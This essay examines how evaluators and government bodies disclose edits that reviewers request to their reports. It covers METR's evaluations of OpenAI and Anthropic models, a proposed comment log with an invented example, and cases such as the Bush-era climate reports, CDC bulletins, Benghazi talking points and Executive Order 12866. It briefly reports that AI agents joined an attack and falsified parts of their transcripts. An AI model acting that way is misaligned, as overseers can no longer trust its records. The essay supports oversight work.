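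In a comment on METR's GPT-5 report, Sato referred readers to a "note on independence". METR's next two reports on OpenAI models, published seven months apart, each included such a note, with almost the same footnote. Both times, METR described an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and would not approve conclusions about risk. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluations as robust formal oversight.

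METR's assurance that it made no changes it considered problematic could mean that it made no changes, or that it made many it thought harmless. METR used the same wording for both reports, so readers also cannot tell whether one review was more intrusive than the other.

A redaction can weaken a report without changing its conclusions. Sato's list of redactions from the GPT-5 report included details of an "assurance checklist", a set of questions METR had asked OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explained that OpenAI's answers had made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. The redaction therefore removed detail about evidence METR had relied on, making its reasoning harder to check. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR included a table summarising OpenAI's assurances, called the summary accurate, and stated that it had not independently verified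 the assurances.

METR says it edited the emphasis and tone of the Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback, which it says it did not do for the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation two months earlier. Emphasis and tone can affect how serious a reader thinks an incident was, so some of these edits may have been material, but METR does not identify the passages. It stands by its substantive claims. It also acknowledges that the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in affected its judgement during drafting, editing and redaction.

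METR made the redactions in that report easier to spot than the edits. Its private report to OpenAI included more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. METR paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets, so readers can tell which words are the agents' own.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that nobody should call *Brief independent investigation* independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could refuse access next time. This is too harsh on the findings, since METR published plenty that was embarrassing for OpenAI, including that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that some had falsified parts of their transcripts. The commenter has a stronger case on the editing, because readers can rely only on METR's account of how much it mattered.

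Another commenter objected to the limits on the investigation itself, which covered seven questions and a period that OpenAI had defined. METR also could not query the main model involved. A record of comments on the draft would not show those limits, because they applied before there was a draft. METR disclosed them separately.

METR's most detailed record comes from its review of Anthropic's R&D section. METR shared a list of disagreements with Anthropic on March 25, 2026, a draft on April 14, and both the original and the updated review on April 27. In March, METR (2026) had also published two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, one covering the February 11 version and the other a later version that METR received on March 3.

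Publishing both versions is useful because a reviewer may have a good reason to remove a criticism. METR rated Anthropic's miscounted survey response a significant issue in its original review, but dropped it from the main text of the updated one because it expected Anthropic to correct the mistake. Someone who read only the updated summary would read that METR had no issues with how Anthropic presented its evidence, and would find the explanation in a footnote.

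Anthropic also allowed METR to say publicly throughout the process that the review was under way, so outsiders could have asked what had happened to it if the company had used its veto. They would have had no such clue about a silent withdrawal from the *Frontier Risk Report*. METR hopes to limit future reviews by Anthropic to redactions, with no general veto.

### When a developer summarises outside findings

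Sometimes an evaluator publishes nothing and the developer describes the evaluator's findings in a system card, so readers cannot tell what the developer left out. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots under nondisclosure agreements, which gave METR no right to disclose its findings outside the companies. OpenAI mentioned the GPT-4 work in its system card.

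In these cases the developer is the author, so the evaluator needs a chance to check the draft. If Eleos AI Research had checked the final summary of its findings in the Claude Mythos Preview card, Anthropic might not have had to correct it a day after publication. A developer should also state who wrote the summary. Better still, it can print the evaluator's summary in full and add the developer's comments underneath. The contract should let the evaluator publish a correction if the developer misstates the findings.

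When the evaluator also publishes its own report, readers can compare it with the developer's account, which may be better in places. After METR published its GPT-5 evaluation, Sato confirmed that METR had tested the version called gpt-5-thinking and agreed that it should have specified this. He added that OpenAI's system card was clearer about this.

Databases of results can obscure this difference in authorship. Reuel and colleagues use a field that classifies the evaluator's relationship to the model as first-party, third-party or collaborative. A system card's summary of an outside evaluation doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, because the developer wrote the summary. A second field could record who wrote the text.

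### Keeping a comment log

A comment log lists the changes that reviewers requested and what the evaluator did about each one. Keeping one takes little work if the evaluator sets it up before sharing any findings.

1. **Record the terms.** Note who will see the draft, how long they will have it, what they may do, and which questions or models the developer has ruled out. Agree in advance that the evaluator may publish these terms even if the developer blocks the report.
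2. **Freeze the draft.** Save the exact file, record its date and hash, and send the same file to every reviewer. Freeze any findings shared earlier, too. METR gave Anthropic its list of disagreements 20 days before the draft, so a log that began with the draft would have missed the first round of discussion.
3. **Log each request.** Record the date, the passage, the change requested, the source, the reason, the outcome and who decided it. Include requests that the evaluator refused, and those that arrived by phone or chat.
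4. **Compare the frozen draft with the final text.** Match every difference to a request or to the evaluator's own editing. If a difference matches neither, the log is incomplete.
5. **Publish the log.** If confidentiality prevents this, publish a count of requests by type and outcome, and describe each material change as fully as the terms allow.

Even a count of redactions can be informative. METR's statement that "no redactions happened" in its review of Anthropic's R&D section is a count of zero, and it fully answers whether anything was redacted.

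There is also a precedent for publishing requests together with the response. In October 2025, METR published its recommendations on OpenAI's safety experiments with the gpt-oss models, along with OpenAI's follow-up. METR was commenting on the developer's work, but the same format would suit a developer's comments on an evaluator's draft. A common standard would save each evaluator from negotiating the format separately. The format could be included in AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations to which METR staff contributed (METR, *November 2025 Progress Report*, 2025).

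A change log cannot include what the evaluator decided not to write. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. That could affect the text without any company requesting a change, and METR could disclose it only in a general statement, which it did.

### Naming a person, an office or an organisation

Every entry needs to say who asked for the change. The simplest way is to name the organisation, as in "OpenAI asked for this change". Companies are likely to accept this, and it assigns responsibility to the organisation that stands to benefit. But readers won't know whether the request came from an engineer correcting a figure or a publicist softening a sentence.

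Naming the office gives readers a better idea of the motive. METR understood OpenAI's review of the GPT-5.6 Sol report as a check for confidential information, which is a natural job for lawyers. METR disclosed that the communications team took part as well as the legal team, so readers can take into account that the communications team's work includes protecting the company's image. However, naming only the office can shield a senior person who gave the instruction, and if the office is very small, naming it may still identify an individual.

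Naming the person who requested a change lets others ask them for an explanation, and may make them more careful about what they request. It can also lead readers to blame the wrong person. For example, a junior employee who copies a director's comments into a shared document would appear to have written them. People who expect their names to be published may also make their requests by phone, hoping to keep them off the record.

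A reasonable default is to publish each person's office and keep their name in the private log. Anyone who has the authority to approve or block the report should be named publicly, however, because that person makes the final decision and should be senior enough to answer for it. In a government department, the log should distinguish technical staff from political advisers, whose interests may be quite different. The evaluator should also record the role of the person on its side who accepted each change.

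### An invented log

The log below is invented. An evaluator has tested whether a fictional developer's model can break into computer networks. According to the draft, the model succeeded in 14 of 40 tasks.

| Request | Source and reason | Outcome | What readers need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discount three successes | Research team: the model could see the answers | Accepted for two after checking the transcripts; score cut from 14 to 12 | Full entry |
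| 2. Remove the name of a monitoring tool | Security team: confidential | Refused, because the developer had already named it publicly | Count only |
| 3. Replace "can attack small company networks without help" with "shows some potential in cyber tasks" | Communications team: "more balanced" | Partly accepted: "attacked simulated small company networks without help" | Full entry |
| 4. Remove the number of days the evaluator had with the final model | Legal team: confidential | Accepted, as the contract required | A marked gap and the type of information removed |
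| 5. Correct the spelling of a researcher's name | Research team: typing error | Accepted | Count only |

The first request lowered the success rate from 35% to 30%. The evaluator was right to accept it for the two tasks whose answers the model had seen. But the developer wanted its model to look less dangerous, so it had reason to search for faults only among the successes. By contrast, METR reviewed failed runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found seven flawed tasks. Excluding them raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this a "highly biased procedure" because it had examined only failures. In the invented case, the evaluator should check the 26 failed tasks for faults that held the model back, and record whether it did so.

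The third request would have replaced a clear finding with a vague one. When the evaluator reread the sentence, they noticed that it did not make clear that the networks were simulated. A reader needs all three wordings to see that the final one is more accurate than the draft and much stronger than what the communications team wanted.

The fourth change matters because the length of access limits how thoroughly the evaluator could test the model. A poor result after two days of access is weaker evidence of safety than the same result after three weeks. The evaluator can't publish the number, but it can write "length of access removed at the developer's request" in its place.

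If the contract allowed only one sentence about the changes, the evaluator should write that after the developer's review it lowered a score, reworded a finding and removed a detail about its access to the model. A count such as "five requests: two accepted, two partly accepted, one refused" would be accurate but almost useless, because it gives a misspelled name the same weight as a missing test condition.

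## Edits to official reports that came out through leaks and inquiries

Government departments rarely publish a log of the changes officials requested to a draft. Most of what outsiders know about such changes comes from employees who leaked drafts and legislators who demanded them. In three American cases, enough documents became public to reconstruct much of the editing. None of the cases concerns AI, but the writers were in much the same position as CAISI's staff. They were specialists, and officials with a political interest in their text could comment on it before publication.

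### Climate science reports, 2002–2003

The main editor in this case was Philip Cooney, chief of staff of the White House Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), which helps set the administration's environmental policy. Cooney was a lawyer without scientific training. Before 2001 he led the climate team at the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's largest trade group. He and a colleague, Bryan Hannegan, marked up drafts by government scientists.

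Many of their edits changed only a word or two. The best-documented examples come from the *Strategic Plan for the Climate Change Science Program*, a guide to federal research that the administration released in July 2003. In October 2002, the draft said that warming temperatures "will also affect Arctic land areas", and Cooney changed "will" to "may". A June 2003 draft defined mitigation as reducing the causes or effects of "human-induced change in climate", and CEQ deleted "human-induced".

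*Political Interference with Climate Change Science under the Bush Administration* (2007), a report by the Democratic majority on the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, lists at least 181 edits that exaggerated or emphasised scientific uncertainty and at least 113 more that played down the human role in warming. These edits, at least 294 in total, were made to drafts over four rounds of editing. The committee said only that "dozens" of each kind appeared in the final plan, so anyone who cites 294 as the number of changes to the published text is probably overstating it. Committee staff had given the same two figures nine months earlier, in a memo for the committee's *Full Committee Hearing on Political Interference with Science* (2007).

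The public learned of the editing on June 8, 2005, more than two and a half years after the first edits, when the New York Times published Revkin (2005), *Bush Aide Softened Greenhouse Gas Links to Global Warming*. Revkin's source was the Government Accountability Project, which gives legal help to whistleblowers. It represented Rick Piltz, who had resigned in March from the office that coordinated the climate research. The count came almost two years after the article. The House committee first asked for documents in July 2006, and CEQ resisted handing over many of them before it produced about 27,000 pages.

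Cooney left the White House two days after the article appeared, and ExxonMobil hired him, according to the American Institute of Physics' *The Discovery of Global Warming* (2005). The House inquiry began with support from both parties, but each party issued its own report at the end.

### Who had the final say on the climate reports

The administration defended the edits as ordinary review. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Scott McClellan* (2005), held the day the article appeared, the press secretary said that some 15 agencies commented on such reports, that both policy staff and scientists took part, and that the president's science office approved the results. He added that the National Academies of Science had praised the research plan. The academy's reviewers had largely endorsed the plan, as Revkin reported, but McClellan omitted their warning that the vetting procedures could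 lead to excessive political interference.

Republicans on the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform made a fuller case in their *Preliminary Minority Views on Draft Committee Report* (2007). They pointed out that James Mahoney, a meteorologist who directed the climate programme, had final authority over its reports and had rejected some of the proposed edits. Cooney had testified that he relied on a 2001 report from the National Academy of Sciences, which described real uncertainties, including about climate change's effects on health. The Republicans also complained that the Democrats had judged edits from 2002 by the science of 2007, without asking independent scientists to review the edits.

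Some of this editing is fair, because changing "will" to "may" can make a sentence more accurate. The Republicans defended the Arctic edit on those grounds. The count also doesn't show how lopsided the editing was, because readers don't know how many of CEQ's edits were neutral or made the language stronger.

The argument about Mahoney is weaker because one of his memos survives. In November 2002, he and a colleague, Richard Moss, wrote to Cooney about *Our Changing Planet*, the programme's annual report to Congress. They had accepted about 80% of CEQ's roughly 110 revisions but objected to others. One revision implied that better climate models would provide information about effects on ecosystems only "in the long run", and they replied that research was already providing it. They also warned that deleting a paragraph on research needs would make the summary "less accurate and less balanced".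 The published report included the phrase and omitted the paragraph. Mahoney may have changed his mind or decided that the argument was not worth having. Either way, his formal authority did not preserve wording that he had defended in writing.

Cooney also used the academy's report selectively. In a draft of the Environmental Protection Agency's *Report on the Environment*, he deleted a sentence quoting the academy's conclusion that human activities were causing greenhouse gases to accumulate. He sent one set of edits with a note reading "These changes must be made". He later testified that the note was not an order and that he had only wanted the agency to stop ignoring his comments.

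The agency's staff gave its head, Christine Todd Whitman, three options: accept the edits, drop the climate section, or refuse the edits and try to negotiate. They thought that only negotiation could produce a credible section, but warned that it might antagonise the White House. Whitman dropped the section. CEQ's chairman testified that dropping it was her idea, and that she preferred to refer the public to a longer document that many scientists had worked on. Readers of the published draft could notice that it didn't cover climate change, but they couldn't see the staff's advice or the edits that prompted it.

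### The CDC's weekly reports, 2020

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes much of its research on outbreaks in the *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report*. During the COVID-19 pandemic, pressure on the series came mainly from the public affairs office of the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the CDC. Michael Caputo, a political ally of President Trump, took over that office in April 2020 and brought in Paul Alexander as an adviser. In a subpoena letter that December, Clyburn (2020), the Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee investigating the pandemic response, wrote that the two men had tried for months to influence or block the reports.

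In October 2022, the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis reported that political appointees had targeted at least 19 CDC scientific reports and had altered or delayed at least five. If those figures are close to complete, about three-quarters of the targeted reports came out on time and unaltered. The appointees changed a weekly report in May 2020 to play down evidence of the virus's early spread, and they delayed an advisory about a dangerous inflammatory syndrome in children. The advisory was not part of the weekly series, so the count covers more than one kind of publication.

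The emails also show that Alexander removed language he thought too "heavy" from a draft CDC statement on the American death toll to make it "more positive". This was a press statement, not a scientific report, but the same office was trying to influence both.

Charlotte Kent, the editor-in-chief of the weekly reports, gave a different account. Republicans published extracts from her testimony in *Select Subcommittee Witness Confirms No Politicization of CDC Scientific Publications* (House Oversight Committee, 2020). She said that she had protected the reports' scientific integrity and that nobody outside the CDC had delayed one. The CDC's director, Robert Redfield, had asked for two edits to a report on a summer camp in Georgia and for a two-day delay. Kent considered the edits minor and the new date sensible. The Republicans did not publish the edits, so readers could not judge whether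 they were minor.

Kent and the subcommittee disagree partly because they counted different things. Redfield worked inside the CDC, so Kent would not have counted his request as outside interference. An edit to a report's emphasis could also meet her standard of scientific integrity and still count as an alteration under the subcommittee's. These differences do not settle whether politics influenced the reports. The subcommittee had nearly two more years to gather evidence, including interviews with 19 senior officials, while Kent knew the texts better than almost anyone. A redline showing the changes to each disputed report would help more than further testimony from either side.

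Kent's confidence in the published reports is also compatible with heavy pressure behind the scenes to change them. Hot Air's *House panel releases new evidence on Trump admin interference with CDC* (2021) quotes Anne Schuchat, the CDC's second-in-command, describing an "active effort" by CDC officials to make sure that attempts to alter the reports failed. When such an attempt fails, the published report doesn't show that anyone tried to change it.

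Politico reported the pressure on CDC reports in September 2020, about four months after the May changes. The documents on those changes did not come out until the House subcommittee's 2022 report, about 29 months after the changes were made. The health department denied any political interference. Caputo and Alexander had both left by December 2020, according to PBS's *House panel alleges Trump officials attacked CDC reports about coronavirus spread*.

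Christine Casey, another editor of the series, also testified to the inquiry that a superior, Michael Iademarco, had told her to delete an email in which Alexander threatened to stop the reports. She understood that the instruction came from Redfield. Kent had given a similar account, but Iademarco and Redfield both denied giving the instruction. Whoever was right, an evaluator should keep a copy of its comment log where the people whose requests are logged cannot delete it.

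### The Benghazi talking points, 2012

On September 11, 2012, militants attacked an American diplomatic compound and a nearby CIA base in Benghazi, Libya, killing the ambassador and three other Americans. The House Intelligence Committee asked the CIA what committee members could say in public. The CIA began drafting unclassified talking points on September 14, and officials from the State Department, the White House and other agencies commented on them over roughly the next day. Susan Rice, the ambassador to the United Nations, relied on the final version in television interviews on September 16.

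The first draft stated that Islamic extremists "with ties to al-Qa'ida" had taken part in the attack, but the final version mentioned only "extremists". The officials also removed a passage about the CIA's earlier warnings of extremist threats in the area. Victoria Nuland, the State Department's spokeswoman, had objected that members of Congress could use those warnings to attack her department. Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, made the final cuts. His superior, David Petraeus, wrote that he would just as soon not use the result.

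House Republicans described some of the drafting emails in April 2013, the Weekly Standard and ABC News reported on the successive drafts in May, and the White House released about 100 pages of emails on May 15, eight months after the attack. The full release mattered because one of the leaks had been misleading. ABC had published someone's paraphrase of an email from Ben Rhodes, a White House adviser, and readers took it for a quotation. The paraphrase singled out the State Department's concerns, but the original email, which CNN obtained, did not mention the department.

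Critics of the administration believed officials had hidden embarrassing facts a few weeks before a presidential election. They had good evidence for part of their case. Nuland's objection was openly about her department's reputation, and the passage that worried her was removed.

But the drafts also showed that the White House and the State Department had not invented the most criticised claim, Rice's statement that the attack grew out of a spontaneous protest. The claim was wrong, since there had been no protest in Benghazi before the attack, but the CIA's first draft already described the attack as spontaneously inspired by protests in Cairo. Morell later testified that CIA officers had removed the reference to al-Qaeda, and that he had cut the warnings because they made the CIA seem to be defending itself at the State Department's expense. Officials also wanted to protect classified sources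 and the FBI's investigation.

Congress never agreed on what the episode showed. In January 2014, Democrats on the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the review had been normal but rushed and that no one had attempted a cover-up, while their Republican colleagues remained critical. That November, the Republican-led House Intelligence Committee called the process flawed. The emails support two conclusions that a reader could not have established from the final text alone: the State Department tried to protect its image, but the CIA's mistake about the protest was honest.

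### What the drafts showed

A reader who sees "may" in a published report has no reason to suspect that it was once "will". Even if they saw that edit, they would learn little from it, because careful reviewers often soften claims. A long run of edits in the same direction is more informative. If each edit were independent and equally likely to strengthen or weaken a claim, the chance that ten edits would all weaken the text would be about one in a thousand.

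Such a run shows that the reviewer had a consistent aim, but the aim might be justified, because an honest reviewer will also repeatedly weaken an overconfident draft. To decide whether it was, someone with the right expertise has to compare the edits with the evidence, and the Republicans said nobody had done this for the climate reports. A comment log for an AI evaluation could make this easier by marking each edit as strengthening a claim, weakening it or doing neither. The log would also show the total number of edits, which is missing from the count of 294.

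Naming the office behind an edit sometimes helps the reviewer. The Benghazi drafts look better for the White House because its own staff did not add the story about a protest. But in the climate case, the edits came from a policy office run day to day by a former oil industry lobbyist, which makes an innocent explanation harder to accept, although it does not show that any particular edit was wrong.

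The reason for an edit is also worth recording, because others can check it. CEQ removed nine references to a national assessment of the effects of climate change from drafts of the research plan. Cooney testified that he thought a legal settlement prohibited the administration from mentioning the assessment, but a White House colleague had told him in March 2003 that the lawsuit had ended without any agreement.

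Approval forms tend to hide objections. Before releasing the research plan, Mahoney asked each agency to sign a sheet saying it concurred. Democrats cited Cooney's signature as evidence that he had approved the plan, while the Republican minority said the sheet had no option for refusing. If so, a signature on it is weak evidence that the signer was satisfied. An evaluator that asks its authors to approve a final text should give them a way to record disagreement.

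Reviewers can also lose track of their own edits. In July 2003, Cooney asked Mahoney for assurance that CEQ's comments were in the final plan, because otherwise he would have had to reread more than 330 pages. A comment log would have shown him which comments had been included.

### Which edits come to light

These cases are poor evidence of how often officials distort reports, because people leak drafts when they object to the changes, and legislators investigate when they expect to find something wrong. An author who is grateful for a correction has no reason to resign in protest. One government scientist who criticised Cooney's editing also told Revkin that CEQ had sometimes made valuable suggestions. The committee's count does not include edits like those.

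Many harmful edits probably stay hidden, so the selection also works in the other direction. The climate edits came out because Piltz had copies and was prepared to leave his job. They might have stayed hidden if Cooney had been more careful about what he put in writing. When he forwarded the news that the Environmental Protection Agency would drop its climate section, he asked his colleagues not to discuss it by email.

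Party politics affects which cases get a full investigation. In the climate and CDC cases, the House majority that published the findings belonged to the party opposing the president, and a Republican House pressed a Democratic administration over Benghazi. The climate inquiry began under a Republican chairman and a Republican president, but the count appeared only after Democrats had won the House. A president whose party controls Congress may face far fewer demands for drafts, no matter how heavily officials edit them.

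Surveys can reach some incidents that never become scandals. The House majority's climate report cites a survey by the Union of Concerned Scientists in which 150 federal climate scientists reported at least 435 incidents of political interference over five years, or about three each. This suggests that the leaked edits were not isolated. But surveys also have a selection problem. Scientists with a complaint had more reason to answer, so the results do not measure how common interference was among all federal climate scientists.

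A better estimate would come from choosing published reports at random, whether or not anyone had complained about them, and examining every draft and comment. Rules that always required disclosure would make this material available without a dispute, although officials may object that they would comment less candidly if they expected publication. Until someone does such a study, the absence of a leak is only weak evidence that an official report was published as its authors wrote it.

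## Rules that require officials to disclose their edits

Some official bodies must disclose edits to their drafts whether or not anyone leaks or complains. The best-tested rule of this kind is Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in September 1993. Government auditors have checked three times whether American agencies obey its disclosure requirements, so there are figures on how well it works.

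### The duty in Executive Order 12866

Before a US agency publishes an important regulation, it must send the draft to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office (OMB). OIRA normally has 90 days to clear the draft, suggest changes, or return it with a written explanation.

After the agency publishes the regulation, the order requires it to tell the public, "in a complete, clear, and simple manner", about every "substantive" change it made after sending the draft to OIRA. The agency must also identify the changes it made "at the suggestion or recommendation of OIRA". With both lists, a reader can separate the White House's edits from the agency's own. ASPE, a policy office in the health department, keeps the text of the order online.

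OIRA must also release all the documents it exchanged with the agency during the review, even if the agency decides not to publish the regulation. It must keep a public log of its conversations about the draft with anyone outside the executive branch, including the dates, the names of the people involved and the subject.

The order applies only to regulations, so it did not require anyone to disclose the White House's edits to the climate reports of 2002 and 2003, and it would not cover a CAISI evaluation. It also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so an agency that ignores it risks little more than criticism from auditors.

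### What the auditors found in 2003

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, first checked compliance in 1998 and found complete documentation for only about a quarter of 122 regulations. GAO's *Rulemaking* (2003), a more detailed audit, covered 85 draft regulations from nine health, safety and environmental agencies over the year to June 2002. OIRA returned nine, the agencies withdrew five, and the other 71 changed during the review.

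GAO searched each agency's docket, the public file on a regulation, for a record of the changes to those 71 rules. It judged each docket by what an ordinary visitor could have learned from it.

| | All changes clearly identified | Unclear whether the list was complete | Nothing in the file | Regulations the duty applied to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes during OIRA's review | 23 (45%) | 21 | 7 | 51 |
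| Changes OIRA suggested | 28 (62%) | 12 | 5 | 45 |

Most of the failures were due to poor labelling. Several agencies had filed emails about the edits without stating whether the emails covered every edit. Officials later assured GAO that they did, but a member of the public would not have had that assurance. The percentages may also make agencies look more compliant than they were, because GAO left out regulations for which the agency itself considered none of the changes substantive.

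Some files were nearly useless. One agency had supplied the draft and the published version without marking the differences, and another had photocopied its redline so badly that GAO struggled to read it. The order sets no deadline, and some agencies added records to their files shortly before the auditors arrived or after the auditors asked for them. The workplace safety agency kept its documents with its lawyers to keep the documents out of the official record in a lawsuit. It would have given them to anyone who asked, but the public file did not indicate that they existed.

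Three offices disclosed edits well, and their methods would also suit a comment log for an AI evaluation. The trucking safety agency often marked each change on a redline and noted whether it came from OIRA, from the agency itself or from the office that prints regulations. The water office of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) usually wrote a memo listing all the substantive changes and those OIRA had suggested. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) attached a one-page form on which an official stated whether there had been substantive changes and, separately, whether OIRA had suggested any. The form is useful even when the answer is no, because without it a reader can't tell an unchanged draft from a missing record.

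### Substantive changes and outside influence

Neither the order nor OIRA's guidance defined "substantive". Officials at three agencies told GAO that they counted a change as substantive only if it affected the regulation's legal text or its impact. In practice, most of them also recorded changes to the preamble, the explanation that accompanies a regulation. The narrower definition would have excluded many of OIRA's edits. OIRA's suggestions significantly changed 17 of the 71 regulations, but in another 34 they mainly added, removed or clarified explanatory material.

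GAO's categories would be too coarse for an evaluation report. When the EPA was asked to reword three statements about "using plausible but highly uncertain assumptions" in a proposed regulation on ozone, GAO classed the request as minor. That may be fair for a regulation, whose legal force doesn't come from those statements. But in a report on whether a model is dangerous, the description of uncertainty can be the main finding, so rewording it could easily be a material change.

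Where records existed, they showed significant edits. The EPA had planned to add manganese to a list of hazardous substances. Steel manufacturers and a chemical company took their objections to OIRA after making similar arguments to the EPA without success. OIRA then suggested postponing the decision on manganese, and the EPA dropped the planned addition. GAO also found a letter about a meeting between OIRA and the steel industry that OIRA had not listed in its public log. OIRA later added the meeting.

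Outside parties had contacted OIRA about 11 of the 25 drafts that it significantly changed, returned or had withdrawn. In seven of these cases, at least some of OIRA's actions resembled what regulated companies wanted. GAO could not establish whether the lobbying had influenced OIRA, which might have reached the same view anyway. A log can show that a company asked for a change shortly before an official requested it, but not why the official did so.

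Disclosure can also vindicate a reviewer. OIRA suggested making the requirements for cooling systems at existing power stations more flexible, which the electricity industry had also wanted. An environmental group had argued for uniform national standards instead. Estimates showed that OIRA's approach would bring somewhat smaller benefits than the EPA's at much lower cost, so the net benefit was larger. Disclosure let readers see the economic case for OIRA's choice, even if they disagreed with it.

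### Editing before the clock starts

OIRA often read drafts informally, weeks or months before an agency submitted them. It told GAO that it could have the most influence at this stage, before agencies became attached to their positions. But it interpreted the order as requiring disclosure only of changes made after formal submission. The formal review could last a single day, so an agency could accept OIRA's most important edits before submitting its draft and then truthfully report no changes.

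OIRA's own disclosures had a second gap. The office released only documents exchanged by its branch chiefs and more senior staff, although its desk officers handled most of the exchanges with agencies.

GAO recommended closing both gaps. OIRA replied that disclosing informal edits could have a "chilling effect" on its discussions with agencies. GAO saw no sign of this at agencies that already disclosed such edits, but those agencies had chosen to do so, and others might have reacted differently. GAO also drew a workable distinction, accepting that officials should be able to discuss a regulation in general terms without recording the conversation, but that they should log specific changes to a draft.

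The administrator of OIRA accepted that the audit's facts were well grounded but argued that GAO had not shown a need for more disclosure. He called the existing level of transparency "unprecedented".

### The 2009 audit and the recommendations

GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) examined a much smaller sample of 16 regulations. OIRA had reviewed 12 of them, and ten of those had changed. Record-keeping had improved since 2003, and every sampled agency now had some documentation of OIRA's reviews. But the public records identified the source of the changes for only four of the eight regulations with substantive changes. Eight regulations are too few to tell whether attribution had improved or worsened from the 2003 figure of 62%, especially as the agencies were not quite the same.

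One of the four failures was an FDA regulation on dietary supplements. The draft required manufacturers to keep samples for three years, and the final version required two. FDA filed 62 marked-up documents on paper. A patient reader could have found every edit in them but couldn't have learned who wanted it, because FDA didn't attribute the changes.

Moving the files online had made some of them hard to find. GAO's auditors searched the government's website by title and by official number, and found only one of the four FDA regulations and one of the four from the EPA. When they searched the dockets for "12866", "OIRA" and "OMB", they could identify only half of the changed regulations. GAO therefore recommended standard labels for these records and a clear statement in each final regulation of whether the review had led to substantive changes.

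GAO made eight recommendations to OMB in 2003, and OMB carried out only one, making its log of outside meetings clearer. GAO made four more in 2009, which OMB agreed had merit but did not act on. When GAO asked again in July 2014, OMB had nothing to add. The 2009 audit also recommended that other agencies track how long regulations take to write, and they carried out all of its recommendations to them. OMB may have done less because GAO was asking it to expose its own influence.

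An OIRA official told GAO in 2009 that the office did not monitor whether agencies met their disclosure duties for each regulation. Only auditors had that job, and they came every few years.

### The order today

The order has outlasted several changes of government. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rulemaking* says that President Obama asked for possible changes to it in 2009 and reaffirmed many of its principles in 2011. *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* (Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi, 2026) reports that the current administration has left the order in effect and formally endorsed it, but has changed how it works in practice.

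The disclosure duty formally covers more agencies now than it did when GAO checked. Executive Order 14215, published in the Federal Register in February 2025, changed the definition of "agency". OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) explains that regulators previously exempt from White House review must now submit their drafts. The amended text in Regulation Writers' *Regulatory Planning and Review* still contains both disclosure duties, word for word. The government's *Executive Order Review Search Results* listed 181 drafts awaiting review in late November 2026, including one from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which was formerly exempt.

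OIRA's reviews are getting shorter. In October 2025, its acting administrator, Jeffrey Clark, issued a memo to speed up the removal of regulations. The Regulatory Review's *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process* (2025) reports that Clark complained in the memo about the "ossification" of the process. According to Fraas and colleagues, the memo normally allows 14 days to review the repeal of a regulation that is unlawful on its face, and 28 days for other deregulatory measures. Part of the memo covers "early and substantive discussions with OIRA", according to an outline by the lawyer Walter Wright. If OIRA still requires disclosure only of changes made after formal submission, more of the editing could now go undisclosed.

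Agencies do not always follow the order. It also requires a regular public agenda of planned regulations, but CEI's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* (2026) found that the fall 2025 and spring 2026 editions had not appeared by mid-2026. CEI, a think tank that favours deregulation, had to compile its own list. GAO's compliance figures are now at least 17 years old, so they are a weak guide to what agencies disclose today.

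### Other agencies' comments on chemical assessments

The EPA once went further than the order for a type of document that is more like an AI evaluation. Its Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) assesses how toxic individual chemicals are. The assessments are not regulations, but regulators rely on them to decide, for example, how thoroughly someone must clean up a polluted site. Other departments comment on the drafts, and some have a direct financial interest. For example, the Department of Defense may have to pay to clean up its own bases.

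A procedure that the EPA adopted in April 2008 kept these comments confidential. GAO objected that year, arguing that the public should see them, particularly comments from agencies that an assessment might affect. In May 2009, under a new administration, the EPA reversed the policy and made written comments from the White House and other agencies part of the public record. It later posted the drafts it had circulated, the comments with the name of the agency that sent them, and its responses to the comments it considered most important.

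A reader could therefore compare what the Department of Defense requested with what the EPA did, and see any requests the EPA refused. Executive Order 12866 doesn't require agencies to list refused requests, although they may appear in the documents OIRA releases. The policy had two weaknesses. It covered only written comments, so a telephone call left nothing to post, and it let the EPA choose which comments to answer publicly.

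In July 2025, the EPA announced that it would close its Office of Research and Development, which ran IRIS. The 2009 policy required the agency to publish comments on its assessments, but not to keep producing assessments. A government that dislikes this kind of disclosure can therefore avoid it by cutting the programme, without changing the rule.

### The climate panel's comments and its closed rooms

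The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, publishes a fuller record than the other bodies discussed here. Experts and governments review successive drafts of each report. After the IPCC finishes the report, it publishes the drafts and the written comments, along with each commenter's name and the authors' response. The 2021 volume on the physical science of climate change received 78,007 comments. Most responses are short, but they show whether the authors accepted an objection and often why.

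The process changes at the last stage, when government delegates meet the authors to approve each volume's Summary for Policymakers line by line. The summary is a few dozen pages long and is the only part most officials and journalists read. The delegates must reach consensus, so any one of them can hold up a sentence. The authors can refuse wording that contradicts the underlying report, but they have less power to keep an accurate passage that a government wants to delete.

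This caused a dispute in April 2014, when governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of a volume on reducing emissions. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter that delegates had removed almost three-quarters of the text on that subject. He wrote that they would approve the text only if nothing in it made any government uncomfortable, and he suggested "Summary by Policymakers" as a better title. Delegates also removed figures that grouped countries by income to show whose emissions were growing.

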